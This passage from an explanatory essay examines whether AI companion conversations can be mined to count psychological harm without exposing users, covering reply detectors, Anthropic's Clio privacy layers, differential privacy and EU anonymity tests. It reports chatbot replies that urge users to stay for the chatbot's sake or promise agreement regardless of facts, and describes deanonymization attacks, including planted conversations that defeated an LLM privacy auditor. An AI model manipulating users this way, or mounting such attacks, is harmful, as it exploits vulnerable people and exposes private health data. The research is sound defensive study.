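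Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by studying what the chatbot writes. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Microsoft, argues that software can't detect psychological harm directly, because the harm depends on the person and may develop over many conversations. The researchers look instead for eight kinds of reply that could plausibly contribute to harm. In four of them, the chatbot claims to have consciousness, human experiences, a body or emotions. In the other four, it asks the user to stay for the chatbot's sake, presents itself as better than human relationships, promises to agree regardless of the facts, or helps the user invade someone's privacy.

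The researchers generated 47,062 replies by having an AI play the user in conversations with several models, and a language model labelled them. A human annotator checked 2,959 of the labels and agreed with 92.4%. The team then built a two-stage detector. A simple program that needs little compute picks out suspicious replies, and a language model examines only those. On replies the human had labelled, the detector achieved an average precision of 86% and a recall of 76%. Precision would probably be lower in everyday use, where such replies are rarer.

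Akpinar and colleagues also tried the detector on 6,237 chatbot replies to people whose conversations showed signs of delusion, and it flagged 14.9% of them. Once a chatbot had shown one of the behaviours, it was 3.6 to 7.3 times as likely as usual to show the same one in its next reply. For the public conversations in WildChat, the reported rate was 1.5% for the detector and 0.4% for the language model alone. These rates seem inconsistent, since the detector flags only replies that the language model also flags.

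Role-play made real companion conversations harder to label correctly. In excerpts that Replika users posted on Reddit, the language model on its own flagged 26.7% of replies for claiming to have a body. Most of these replies contained stage directions between asterisks, which may have been part of a story that both sides understood as fiction. The detector did better, with an estimated precision of 76% across six of the behaviours, but the researchers checked only 100 flagged labels.

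This approach suits a company that wants to find faults in its own product, because the company can change what its chatbot writes and doesn't have to guess whether Dana is ill. The researchers also designed it to limit the need to use what she wrote, and they suggest testing it on artificial and public conversations instead of having staff routinely read private ones. This reduces the intrusion but doesn't end it, because a reply can reveal a good deal about the message it answers.

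The method can't detect debt, violence or contaminated pills, and it covers only part of the harm a chatbot may do. The eight behaviours don't include simply confirming a user's delusion or failing to offer help to someone who is suicidal. The results also don't show that people who receive more flagged replies end up worse off. Akpinar and colleagues think the most important next step is to link such measurements to independent assessments of users.

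### Evidence that would settle the question

The best test would use volunteers who let software label their conversations and agree to clinical interviews and the use of their medical records. Researchers could then see how many of the people with a real plan for suicide the software had found, and how many of the people it flagged were well. By repeating the interviews, they could also learn whether a person's condition had worsened before or after the chatbot began to encourage a delusion.

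Such a study would have to be large. At a rate of 0.15%, even 50,000 volunteers would include only about 75 people with suicidal plans in a typical week, so researchers would need to recruit extra people at high risk or follow everyone for longer. Volunteers would be a biased sample for estimating how common distress is, but researchers could use them to measure the software's errors, provided distressed volunteers write to a chatbot in much the same way as distressed people who decline to take part. Researchers could then use those error rates to correct the count for all users, ideally after checking some flagged conversations from outside the study.

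Companies should also compare their counts with independent data. If a chatbot company's counts of suicidal users by age and region rose and fell with the CDC's emergency records over several years, health officials would have good reason to take the company's early warnings seriously. A mismatch would be harder to interpret, because those records miss most suicide attempts. For dependence and delusion, researchers would have to collect comparison data themselves by repeating the same clinical interviews with a random sample of the public every year.

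## Can individuals be kept out of the results?

A company could count its distressed users accurately and still expose some of them. Suppose it publishes a description of a group of users who work nights in hospitals and have planned to hurt themselves. A former partner who knows that Dana is a radiographer and sleeps badly might guess that she is one of them. Anthropic tries to prevent this by removing identifying details in several stages. This has protected users from people who only read the results, but in tests on a copy of the system it sometimes failed against an attacker who could add conversations beforehand. Google researchers have proposed adding random noise instead, which provides a mathematical guarantee of privacy but can make small counts useless.

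### The layers of Anthropic Insights

Anthropic ran the studies in its 2026 pilot on Anthropic Insights, a tool formerly called Clio. The tool has four layers of protection, as Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) explain in *Clio*.

If the tool sampled Dana's conversation, Claude would first write a short summary that answered the analyst's question and left out private details. Her name and her hospital's name should disappear at this stage, so they never reach later stages.

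The software then groups similar summaries and drops any group with too few conversations or too few accounts. If it checked only the number of conversations, Dana could fill a group by herself by writing about her plan every night.

Claude next writes a title and description for each remaining group, again with instructions to leave out anything private, which gives it a second chance to omit a detail that slipped into one summary. Finally, a model acting as an auditor grades each description from 1 to 5 for privacy, and the software removes any that score 1 or 2. The standard, as written, is fairly strict. A description fails if it points to a 100-person village or a 15-person business, but it can pass if it narrows the possibilities to a few thousand people.

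Tamkin and colleagues tested the layers on 5,000 conversations with Claude. About 10% of the original conversations contained private information, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the group descriptions. An automated auditor graded the text, so these figures depend on its accuracy. It correctly classified about 98% of 1,237 test examples, but the researchers had created the unsafe ones by inserting invented private details, such as names and addresses, into harmless descriptions. An auditor that catches such details may still miss a combination of ordinary facts that identifies someone.

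The protections also limit what the tool can find. Tamkin and colleagues say it is not useful for identifying rare behaviour, and it doesn't support analysis by geography. A health department couldn't use it to learn that a few dozen people in one city had taken the same contaminated pills.

### What summaries can leak

Keeping individuals out of the results depends largely on how the software describes each group of conversations. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) generated 3,000 artificial conversations and planted traceable details in many of them, such as invented email addresses and phone numbers. Mehta then grouped the conversations by topic and checked whether the planted details appeared word for word in the group descriptions.

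When the descriptions quoted example conversations, only 51 of the 1,835 planted details appeared, so any one person's risk was under 3%, but 50 of the 52 groups with planted details leaked at least one. Mehta then withheld groups of fewer than 25 conversations and had software delete anything that looked like an identifier. After these changes, no planted details leaked, but the number of published groups fell from 54 to 32.

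The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because Mehta wrote the deletion rules to match the kinds of details he planted. The rules would miss a description like "a radiographer whose brother drowned last spring". Mehta also tested the two protections only together, so his results don't show how much each contributed. The test does show that a company should never illustrate a published finding with a quotation from a user who hasn't agreed to it. Anthropic Insights tells Claude to describe groups in general terms, which avoids the most obvious leak.

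### Conversations without names

Releasing whole conversations with the names removed is much riskier than releasing descriptions of groups. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews that its interviewing tool had conducted with professionals about their use of AI. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used ordinary AI models with web search to link six of 24 interviews with scientists to published works, which in some cases identified the person interviewed. *AgentDoxx* (2026) extended the search to all 1,250 interviews and reports 43 verified matches, or 3.4%, though the researchers had no list of true identities to check them against.

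Scientists are unusually easy to identify because they publish the work they talk about. Dana's message might match nothing on the web, but someone who knows her could recognize her without searching. Li's attack took only a few plain-language instructions, so a curious relative could attempt something similar.

A model can still infer some personal details about users after what they say about themselves is deleted. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), Zaman and Garimella of Rutgers University studied complete ChatGPT histories donated by 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed every message that their software flagged as directly stating the user's age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. They then asked Llama 3.3, a model that anyone can download, to infer each person's country, gender and age bracket from the remaining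 messages.

The table shows the model's F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into a single number. A perfect score is 1.

| | Llama 3.3 | Always choosing the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Age bracket | 0.51 | 0.23 |

Most of the information about country and gender was already present in the first 5% of a history. But the result for country may overstate the problem. Zaman and Garimella write in their introduction that they removed named places and organisations, but their methods section describes using that filter only to measure how much people disclosed. If place names stayed in, country was easier for the model to infer. Many Brazilians also wrote in Portuguese, which revealed their country.

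The model's mistakes followed stereotypes. It tended to assume that people who discussed technical subjects were male and that people who wrote fluent English were American. It correctly identified only half of the women and none of the 59 users aged 45 or over. These mistakes also matter for public health, because a company that relied on this model to guess its users' ages would have missed the rise in suspected suicide attempts that the CDC found among people aged 55 to 64.

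Knowing that someone is a woman in Nigeria narrows the list of people she could be without identifying her, but a long conversation history contains many other clues. Researchers who collect donated histories should therefore treat them as identifiable even after deleting names, and keep them on secure systems instead of publishing them.

### An attack on a copy of the system

The most serious challenge to Anthropic's layers comes from Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*. They attacked a local copy of the tool, not Anthropic's own, using 100 artificial conversations that each gave an invented patient's age, gender, symptoms and disease. They added these one at a time to real conversations from WildChat, ran the tool and tried to recover the disease from the published descriptions.

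They assumed an attacker who knows the target's age, gender and at least one symptom, as a relative or colleague might. The attacker also knows how the tool works, can read its results and has a list of diseases the target might have. Most importantly, the attacker can add conversations to the collection before the tool analyses it.

When the tool ran on Qwen, a family of Chinese models, with 1,000 WildChat conversations, an attacker who knew one symptom recovered the disease with near certainty in up to 65% of cases. With Claude models, for which Anthropic designed the instructions, the attacker recovered it in 17% of cases. In a further test, the attacker knew five symptoms and the researchers used more conversations.

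| Conversations analysed | Diseases recovered with Claude models |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 8% |
| 100,000 | 2% |

A larger collection protects people better, but 2% still leaves some people exposed. An attacker who knew five of someone's symptoms could often have guessed the disease without the attack. In the cases the attack solved among 100,000 conversations, the researchers estimate that such guesses would have been right about 53% of the time, while the attack was right every time.

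Annamalai and colleagues left the automated audit out of their main tests and tried it separately. Across the four families of models they used, it caught none of the 163 group descriptions that had revealed a disease, and it gave more than half of them the top grade for privacy. The auditor's stated reasons included that there were no names and that the ages, genders and symptoms were ordinary. It had judged each fact separately, but together the facts were enough to reveal the disease to someone who already knew the patient.

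These results do not measure the risk to Claude's users. The patients were fictional, and the copy used Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, to write the summaries. The researchers also made sure that the target's conversation was in the collection. If a company drew 250,000 conversations at random from 100 million, Dana's conversation and each one an attacker planted would have only a 1 in 400 chance of being selected.

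### What the audit did and didn't test

In the 2026 pilot, Anthropic asked the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London to test real results. It gave the lab the group descriptions, a list of the privacy harms it wanted to prevent, and $1,000 in Claude credits. The lab had two weeks to identify a user or cause one of the listed harms, and it failed. It did link one group to a popular open-source program, because the description repeated some of the program's distinctive wording. This exposed no one, but Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users in a group and to make descriptions less likely to copy unusual phrases.

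The audit and the attack tested different things, so their results don't contradict each other.

| | Imperial College London's audit | CLIOPATRA |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Real results from the pilot | Results from a local copy, with invented patients |
| What the attacker could do | Read the results, search public sources and use AI | Read the results and add conversations beforehand |
| What the attacker knew about the target | Anything a member of the public could find | Age, gender and one to five symptoms |
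| Outcome | No user identified | With Claude models, 2 to 26% of diseases recovered |

Anthropic considered planted conversations when it wrote the audit rules, but decided they were not a serious risk. It publishes the dates of a study's sample only afterwards, so an attacker wouldn't know when to act or what question the researchers were asking. The planted conversations would also have to be picked in the random sample, form a large enough group, and get past the automated audit and the staff who read every description. Anthropic calls such an attack possible but "far out of proportion to the reward".

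Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside access weakens this argument. A researcher in the programme, or someone the researcher knows, would know the question in advance and might have a reason to target a particular person. They add that malicious users reportedly do send AI companies huge numbers of automated conversations. They think an audit is most informative when it assumes an attacker stronger than the one who seems most practical today. The group may have a competing interest, since Kairouz works at Google and helped design its rival approach.

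Anthropic has the better argument about the pilot. Each study took one random sample from a period that the public didn't know about, and there is no sign that anyone tampered with it. But Anthropic's argument would be much weaker for continuous public health surveillance. If a health agency asked every companion company the same question every week, an attacker would know the question and the dates. Random sampling would no longer protect anyone if the companies examined every conversation. The agency could reduce the danger by asking for counts in fixed categories instead of written descriptions, which can include a patient's disease.

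Anthropic could largely settle the disagreement by letting a team such as Imperial's plant conversations in a real study, with invented people as targets. The existing audit couldn't detect this weakness because it began after the tool produced its results.

### Differential privacy

Anthropic's layers depend on a model detecting what is private. Differential privacy limits how much one person can influence a published result, whatever the data contain. An analyst adds random noise, and a number called ε (epsilon) sets how strict the limit is. A smaller ε means stronger privacy and more noise.

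Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the formal definition. Take two collections of data, *D* and *D′*, that are identical except that one includes Dana's record and the other doesn't. A method *M* is differentially private if, for every possible set of results *E*,

Pr[*M*(*D*) is in *E*] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[*M*(*D′*) is in *E*],

and the same holds with *D* and *D′* exchanged. If ε is 0.1, exp(ε) is about 1.1, so adding Dana's record can make any result at most about 11% more likely. If ε is 1, it can make a result up to 2.7 times as likely. Someone who reads the result can therefore learn only a limited amount about whether Dana was included, even if they know everybody else's data. Planted conversations don't weaken the guarantee, because it holds for any collection of other records.

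The analyst can add to a count of people a random number from a Laplace distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of √2/ε. This standard deviation, the typical size of the error, is about 1.4 at ε = 1, so the analyst might report a true count of 40 as 39 or 42.

Privacy losses add up, however. Two results about the same people, each with ε = 1, have a total ε of 2. Someone who saw many noisy versions of the same count could average them and get close to the true number. An analyst therefore has to set a total ε, often called a privacy budget, and divide it among all the results.

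### The price of counting rare harms

Suppose a health department wants a weekly count of companion users in one city who mention contaminated pills, and the true count is 40 each week. The department publishes the count for 52 weeks and wants a total ε of 1 to cover anyone who might appear in it every week. Each weekly count then gets an ε of 1/52, and the noise added to it has a standard deviation of 52 × √2, about 74.

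The published count for a typical week could easily be 110 or minus 30. If a new batch of pills raised the true count from 40 to 120, the increase would be about the size of the noise, and the department might well miss it.

The amount of noise depends on the budget and the number of results, not on the size of the count. If the department published a weekly national count of a million people under the same budget, the noise would still be about 74, or less than 0.01% of the count.

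| What the department publishes | True count | Standard deviation of the noise | Noise as a share of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local count every week | 40 | 74 | 184% |
| Local count every month | 173 | 17 | 10% |
| Local count once a year | 2,080 | 1.4 | 0.07% |
| National count every week | 1,000,000 | 74 | 0.007% |

The monthly and yearly rows assume that different people mention the pills each week and that the software counts each person only once per period. Monthly publication would make the local figures usable but would be too slow to warn people about a batch of pills already on the street. The department could also give each weekly count an ε of 1 and accept that someone who appeared in all 52 counts would have much weaker protection. Or it could receive exact counts in confidence, as health departments already receive de-identified hospital records, and add noise only to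 what it publishes. Users would then have to trust the department as well as the company.

The added noise mainly affects studies of local problems. If a chatbot encourages delusions, the company can count cases across all its users. Noise of 74 would be negligible in a figure as large as OpenAI's weekly estimate for psychosis and mania, where errors in classifying the conversations matter far more. A company therefore can't plausibly cite privacy as a reason to withhold a national count of harms that its product may cause.

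### Google's Urania

Descriptions of groups are harder to protect than counts because the analyst can't add a random number to a sentence. Liu and colleagues at Google Research designed Urania to address this problem. It groups summaries of conversations, as Anthropic's tool does, but uses a differentially private method to find the centres of the groups. It then adds noise to the size of each group and drops any group whose noisy size is too small.

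A language model then picks up to five words for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. The software counts how often each word comes up within a group and adds noise to those counts. Another model writes the group's description from the most frequent words alone, without seeing any conversation or summary. Dana's message could add to the counts for "sleep" or "hospital", but her sentences could not be copied into the description.

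Liu and colleagues tried Urania on a public collection of chatbot conversations and compared it with a simplified copy of Anthropic's tool. With a total ε of about 17, Urania covered 72% of the topics that the copy had found. With a total ε of about 5, it covered only 8%, and the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. They couldn't tell which topics had disappeared. An unusual delusion shared by a few hundred users would probably be lost, since the method needs large groups.

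Even the stricter setting gives a weak formal guarantee. At ε = 5, one conversation can make a result up to 148 times as likely, and at ε = 17, up to about 24 million times. In practice, noise can still help at high values of ε. Annamalai and colleagues tried their attack on a version of Urania with ε = 25 and Claude models, and 48% of the attack's answers were correct, compared with 100% against the copy of Anthropic's tool. At ε = 50, the share rose to 65%.

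Urania's privacy guarantee also applies to each conversation rather than each person. If the collection included 30 of Dana's conversations, the ε limiting what the results could reveal about her would be 30 times as large. This especially affects companion users because they return night after night. A company could sample only one conversation from each user, but it would then learn little about harms that develop over months.

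A sensible arrangement would be to use a tool like Anthropic's to discover harms, let only a few people see the descriptions, and then publish noisy national counts of the harms that matter. This would keep most of the useful information and give outsiders very little they could use to learn about individuals, but it would not protect Dana from the people who saw the descriptions.

### The European tests for anonymity

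European privacy law does not apply to anonymous data, so companies have a strong reason to claim that their data are anonymous. In July, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, set out three tests for anonymity in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The draft was open for consultation until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

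"No record isolation" means that the data contains no combination of details unique to one person. A list of conversation summaries would fail this test if only one described a radiographer who works nights and whose brother drowned. "No linkage" means that nobody can match the data to information about the same person held elsewhere, such as a newspaper report of the drowning. "No inference" means that nobody can use the data to draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about an individual.

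Totals can fail the last test. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company publishes the total it pays its engineers, €550,000 a year. An internal report shows that the company has six engineers and that a team of five of them earns €480,000. Anyone with both documents can work out that the sixth earns €70,000. A companion company could make the same mistake by publishing one count for a county and another for all but one of its towns.

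A conclusion about a person counts as meaningful only if it depends on that person's own data. If a study finds that night-shift workers often talk about suicide, a reader may conclude that Dana, a night-shift worker, is at risk, but could have concluded the same if the study had left her out. The finding may still harm night-shift workers as a group, but it doesn't count as Dana's personal data. The EDPB suggests checking an inference by comparing the results with and without the person's record, and differential privacy is based on the same comparison.

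Passing all three tests is enough to show that data are anonymous. If the data fail one, the next step is to examine more closely whether anyone is reasonably likely to identify a person from them. The EDPB thinks AI is making it easier to identify people and recommends reassessing the risk periodically. That is good advice for data a company still controls, but the company can't recall a file it has already published.

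The standard protects everyone in a collection, so an attack that succeeds against one person can be enough to fail it, provided the attacker can tell that it worked. The 2% in CLIOPATRA therefore matters despite being small, because the attacker's answers were almost always right. Under the EDPB's approach, the question would be whether anyone is reasonably likely to mount such an attack, and Anthropic and its critics disagree about that. Anthropic says it assesses each release against the three draft tests.

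Whether data is anonymous can also depend on who holds it. A summary of Dana's conversation might be anonymous to a university that has no means of finding her, but still be personal data for the company if it could match the summary to her account. Anonymising data is itself a use that needs legal grounds, so Replika must still justify using messages even though it promises to anonymise portions of them immediately.

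### The conversations behind the results

Even if the published results revealed nothing about Dana, the original message would still be on the company's servers, where a hacker, a dishonest employee or a court order could expose it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Urania doesn't address this risk. Anthropic's rules for the audit also exclude its general handling of users' data, its internal use of the tool and the security of its computers.

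Anthropic also has a version of the tool with fewer protections, which it uses to find people who break its rules. Tamkin and colleagues explain that this version omits the minimum group sizes and the final audit. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, authorised staff can link its results to individual accounts. A company has good reason to want this when someone is running a fraud, but it means Dana's anonymity depends on which version the company runs, and she can't check that.

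Google has tried to make such checks possible. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a user's device encrypts the data and only secure hardware can process them. The hardware runs approved programs and adds differential privacy to the results. According to Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, outsiders can inspect the whole process, and nobody can see an individual's data during processing.

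This would suit an app that runs on the user's own phone. It would help less with a companion that runs on the company's servers, because the software there has to read Dana's message to answer it and usually stores it for use in later conversations. Secure hardware could protect the analysis but would leave the stored conversation as exposed as before.

Mining adds relatively little to that exposure if the company would have kept the conversations anyway, but it adds more if the company keeps them longer for research or saves the labels its software produces. A thief who stole millions of conversations would have to search them for secrets, but one who stole a file of accounts labelled "suicide risk" would already have a list of vulnerable users. The company can avoid creating that list by deleting the labels as soon as it has counted them. Any sample it keeps to check for errors should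 be small, stored separately from users' accounts and deleted on a fixed date.

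## Would people stop confiding?

Dana can't inspect a company's safeguards, so what she tells her companion depends on what she believes about them. If she learned that software was counting suicidal messages, she might never write hers. She would then miss whatever support the companion gives her, and the company wouldn't have the message it wanted to study. Both supporters and opponents of mining therefore need to know how many people would react this way.

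Even if only a small share of users stopped confiding, the company's counts could become unreliable. Suppose that 600 of the 2,000 distressed users in the earlier example stop mentioning their distress after the company announces a study. They still chat about other things, so the company sees no fall in use. But its measured rate of distress drops from 2% to 1.4%, and it may conclude that its product has become safer. The software that offers users a crisis line would also miss those 600 people.

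### Worried users who keep talking

In interviews, people who confide in chatbots mostly say they worry about privacy but keep confiding anyway. One participant told Vecchione and colleagues that if the company was going to use her data anyway, "let me use it for my advantage". Participants who knew more about companies' data practices weren't reliably more worried or more careful. Instead of stopping, several chose Claude over ChatGPT because of the privacy protections Anthropic promised at the time, and others used temporary chats or a service that required no account. A company that announces mining might therefore lose its most cautious users to a competitor that says nothing.

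Only eight of the 18 participants kept the study's four-week diary. Vecchione and colleagues recruited people who already used a chatbot for support at least once a week and screened out anyone in acute distress, so their sample left out people who had quit over privacy and anyone in Dana's state at 2 a.m.

For *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025), Kwesi, Cao and colleagues interviewed 21 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for their mental health. Thirteen worried that employers, insurers or other outsiders might see their conversations, yet none wanted to stop. Seven wrongly believed that HIPAA or similar rules protected what they wrote, and 17 had only a vague idea of how companies stored or used it. People who think the law protects their conversations haven't accepted mining, and they may well react when they learn that it doesn't.

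Ten of the 21 already held something back or disguised it. Most left out names and dates, which protects them and barely affects a count. But one woman asked the chatbot for a story about "a 65-year-old woman in a book" and then discussed her own troubles as if they were the character's. Software designed to leave novelists out of a count of distressed users would probably leave her out too.

The other 11 took no precautions. Some thought precautions were futile or put immediate relief first, but five hoped that their openness would help other people. One wanted her data to improve AI a little so that others wouldn't go through what she had. Users like her might welcome a study of harm if the company explained it to them.

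A chatbot's manner can also make people less cautious. Almost all participants interviewed for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026) said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathetic, and most took no steps to protect their privacy. A few avoided voice conversations because they feared getting absorbed and revealing too much.

People's caution also depends on who might read their messages. *Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (2026) examines people who share a chatbot account. Some avoided topics or toned down intimate messages in case another user looked. They could be more self-conscious with close friends or siblings than with strangers who split the cost of a subscription. So Dana might hold back less if the reader were an unknown analyst than if it were her sister.

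But some strangers have power over users. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) reports that some women feared the government would subpoena their conversations about abortion. A promise to publish only totals wouldn't reassure them if the company kept the conversations.

### Experiments on what users are told

Researchers have tested parts of this question by varying what they tell people. In the survey by Tran and colleagues, described earlier, users' judgments did not detectably depend on who received the data. Users also considered sharing about as appropriate when the company had only informed them as when it had asked for consent. But these were opinions about invented scenarios, which are a poor guide to what people type. On average, the same users doubted that their chats would stay private, yet 47% had discussed health or wellness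 with ChatGPT and about 27% had used it for mental health support.

Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, came closer to measuring disclosure. They randomly assigned 127 Americans to a chatbot that called itself a stranger and said it would forget the conversation, or to one that called itself a companion and said it would remember. Each person had two short conversations on different days, one about loneliness and relationships and the other about hobbies.

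People were more comfortable when the stranger asked about loneliness, rating their comfort at 5.98 out of 7, compared with 5.54 for the companion. The gap was clear only when loneliness came up in the first conversation. People said they were equally honest with both. They wrote an average of 86 words about loneliness to the stranger and 73 to the companion, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. But the study was too small to rule out an important effect, because the margin of error included people writing about a third less to the companion. The chatbots differed in the relationship they offered as well as in memory, and neither told people that anyone would analyse their words.

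A Swiss experiment tested privacy information more directly, though on a less intimate subject. Wildemann and Ambach (2026), in *Trust by Context, Not by Design?*, had 205 people question a chatbot about upcoming ballot initiatives, then asked them to donate their anonymised conversations to train an open-source model. Before deciding, some saw a label explaining how the project would use and protect the data, some could set limits on its use, some had both and some had neither. In total, 91.7% donated, and neither feature made a significant difference. With so many people agreeing, the experiment had little chance of detecting an increase in donations. People who could set limits often did so, which suggests they cared how their data was used. The result is encouraging for a public body that asks openly, but people decided after they had finished talking, so it doesn't show whether a notice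 would have changed what they said.

### Wikipedia after the Snowden leaks

Stronger evidence that people avoid sensitive subjects under surveillance comes from Wikipedia. In June 2013, Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed how extensively the US National Security Agency monitored the internet. In *Chilling Effects*, Penney compared traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as "car bomb" and "Taliban", before and after the revelations, according to The Washington Times (2016). Traffic fell by nearly 30%, and by more for topics that survey respondents considered especially private, as Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016) reports.

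Penney measured people's behavior rather than their stated intentions. He couldn't randomly assign anyone to hear about the leaks, so part of the fall may reflect changing interest in terrorism. That doesn't easily explain why the fall was larger for the most sensitive topics.

The Wikipedia readers in Penney's study had reason to fear that a government would suspect them of a crime, and they lost little by skipping an article. Dana would lose a nightly source of comfort, so she has more reason to continue. But she reveals more than they did, a plan to hurt herself rather than just an interest in a subject. The leaks also dominated the news, unlike a new clause in a privacy policy, so Penney's result is a better guide to how users might react to a scandal than to a routine notice.

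### HIV tests and reporting by name

Health officials faced a similar question when US states began to require reports naming people with HIV. Opponents feared that people at risk would avoid testing. In a 1998 study, Allyn Nakashima and colleagues at the CDC examined publicly funded testing programmes in six states. The table shows how the number of tests changed in the year after each state introduced the rule.

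| State | All tests | Men who have sex with men | People who inject drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Louisiana | −10.5% | −4.3% | −15.0% |
| Michigan | −2.0% | +5.3% | −34.3% |
| Nebraska | +15.8% | +19.6% | +1.7% |
| Nevada | +48.4% | +12.5% | +18.9% |
| New Jersey | +21.3% | +22.4% | −0.6% |
| Tennessee | +62.8% | −4.1% | +16.6% |

The researchers concluded that the rule did not appear to affect the use of testing at these sites, California Healthline's *HIV/AIDS* reported at the time. The overall declines in Louisiana and Michigan were in line with earlier trends. But tests fell among some of the groups most at risk. In Tennessee, testing grew by more than half while tests among men who have sex with men fell slightly. In Michigan, the total hardly changed, but tests among people who inject drugs fell by about a third. The rule may not have caused these declines, since testing among the same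 groups rose in other states.

Many people may not have reacted to the rule because they didn't know about it. In a survey published by the CDC, most respondents from high-risk groups didn't know their state's policy. They put off testing less often because of reporting by name than because they feared the result or thought they were unlikely to have been exposed. The survey still suggested that reporting by name might lead some people, particularly men who have sex with men, to delay or avoid testing.

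The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which was critical of reporting by name, cited a survey in which 72% of respondents said they would take an HIV test if the state identified them by a code, compared with 61% if it used names. It also cited counts of the immune cells that HIV destroys. These averaged 225 at diagnosis in states that reported names and 304 elsewhere, which suggests that patients in the first group had tested later. Other differences between the states could explain that gap, but delay is a real possibility, and an annual total could easily miss it. Similarly, Dana might still confide in her companion, but only after several more months of distress.

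Reporting someone's name to the state is much more intrusive than adding one person to an anonymous count, so mining might deter fewer people if they understood and believed the difference. Health officials also kept anonymous HIV testing as an alternative. Nakashima warned that some high-risk groups might be deterred without it, and the CDC made offering it a condition of funding unless state law prohibited it, according to *CDC recommends all states make anonymous HIV testing available*.

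A companion company could copy that arrangement by offering a private mode that still showed crisis lines but kept conversations out of every study. Its studies would lose some of the most revealing data, but people would still have somewhere to confide. The company could publish the share of conversations held in private mode, so readers would know how much its counts left out.

### Samaritans Radar

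In 2014, the British suicide-prevention charity Samaritans launched Radar, an app that scanned Twitter posts for signs of suicidal thoughts. People could sign up to receive an email when someone they followed posted something worrying (Prothro, 2025, *Social Media Suicide Watch*). The app didn't tell the writers that it was analysing their posts or alerting others. Critics objected that it invaded privacy and could help stalkers and bullies find people at their most vulnerable. Samaritans withdrew it that November.

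The protest against Radar shows that people may reject scanning even when their words are public and a respected charity does it to save lives. Prothro warns that alerts might discourage people from posting at all, and friends would then lose the chance to notice and help. That is plausible, but the protest doesn't show how many people stopped posting.

Radar also exposed particular people to their followers, while conversation mining produces a count. Users may not see the difference if a company tells them only that it "scans conversations for suicide risk". Dana may be less afraid of appearing in a statistic than of police coming to her door. If the company also intervenes in individual cases, it can't honestly promise that nobody will act on her message, so it needs to explain the two uses separately.

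### What continued use can mean

People might keep confiding after an announcement because they missed it or have nowhere else to turn, though the company might say that they had accepted it. Vecchione and colleagues warn against treating continued use as a sign of trust or acceptance, because many of their participants couldn't afford therapy or didn't want to burden their friends.

If a clear notice told users that their conversations would be mined, those who accept mining would carry on as before. Those who had believed the law protected their conversations might withdraw as soon as they read it. Those with no alternative would probably stay but might write more guardedly, and their staying wouldn't make the study fair to them.

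The most distressed users may not be the first to withdraw, either. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) compares 237 Character.AI users who donated their chat histories with participants who didn't. People who disclosed more to the chatbot were more likely to donate, and people with higher wellbeing were less likely. Donors could remove sensitive passages first and knew that the data would go to researchers, so they may have trusted the study more than they would trust a company. Still, the result is a reason to measure who withdraws.

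### Testing real notices

A company could answer much of this question by randomly assigning users to different notices. One group would see only the existing privacy policy. Other groups would also see a short message in the chat that software counts signs of harm and sends the totals to the company, a university or a health department, depending on the group. Another group would get the same message and a switch to opt out. Researchers would follow everyone for several months, since people may be cautious for a week and then forget about the message.

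Researchers would need to measure more than the number of suicidal messages, which could fall because people were hiding their thoughts, felt better or had told a friend instead. Confidential surveys could ask a sample from each group how they were, what they had kept from the chatbot and whether they had sought help elsewhere. Researchers could also compare how often people opened the crisis line. They should report results separately for people at high risk, who could withdraw, as may have happened in Michigan, without changing the average much.

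The experiment would have to be very large. If 0.15% of users normally express suicidal intent in a week, researchers would need about 235,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of one fifth. Only a company with many users could run it. A university could instead recruit people at high risk. If 30% of them would normally mention suicidal thoughts during the study, about 850 people in each group would be enough to detect the same proportional fall. But these volunteers would already have agreed to take part in research, so they might react less strongly to a notice than other users.

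The main ethical difficulty is that researchers can't measure what people disclose without examining their conversations, including those of the group that received no new notice. Cox and colleagues faced a mild version of this problem. They logged messages that their chatbot had promised to forget, although they used the logs only for technical checks and word counts and didn't read them. Logging messages about suicide after such a promise would be hard to defend. A company should never promise secrecy it doesn't intend to provide, and every notice in the experiment should be true.

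Researchers could ask volunteers to join a study of how people talk to chatbots, get their permission to analyse the conversations, and explain only afterwards that the notices differed. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) describes a study that similarly withheld its focus on privacy to reduce bias. An ethics committee would have to decide whether withholding the purpose was acceptable for people at risk of suicide.

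For the larger experiment, a company that already planned to introduce a notice could show it to randomly chosen users a few months before the rest. Without analysing anyone's messages, it could then compare how often each group returned or opened the crisis line. The company would learn less about what people had stopped saying, but it would not have to mine conversations to find out whether people object to the practice.

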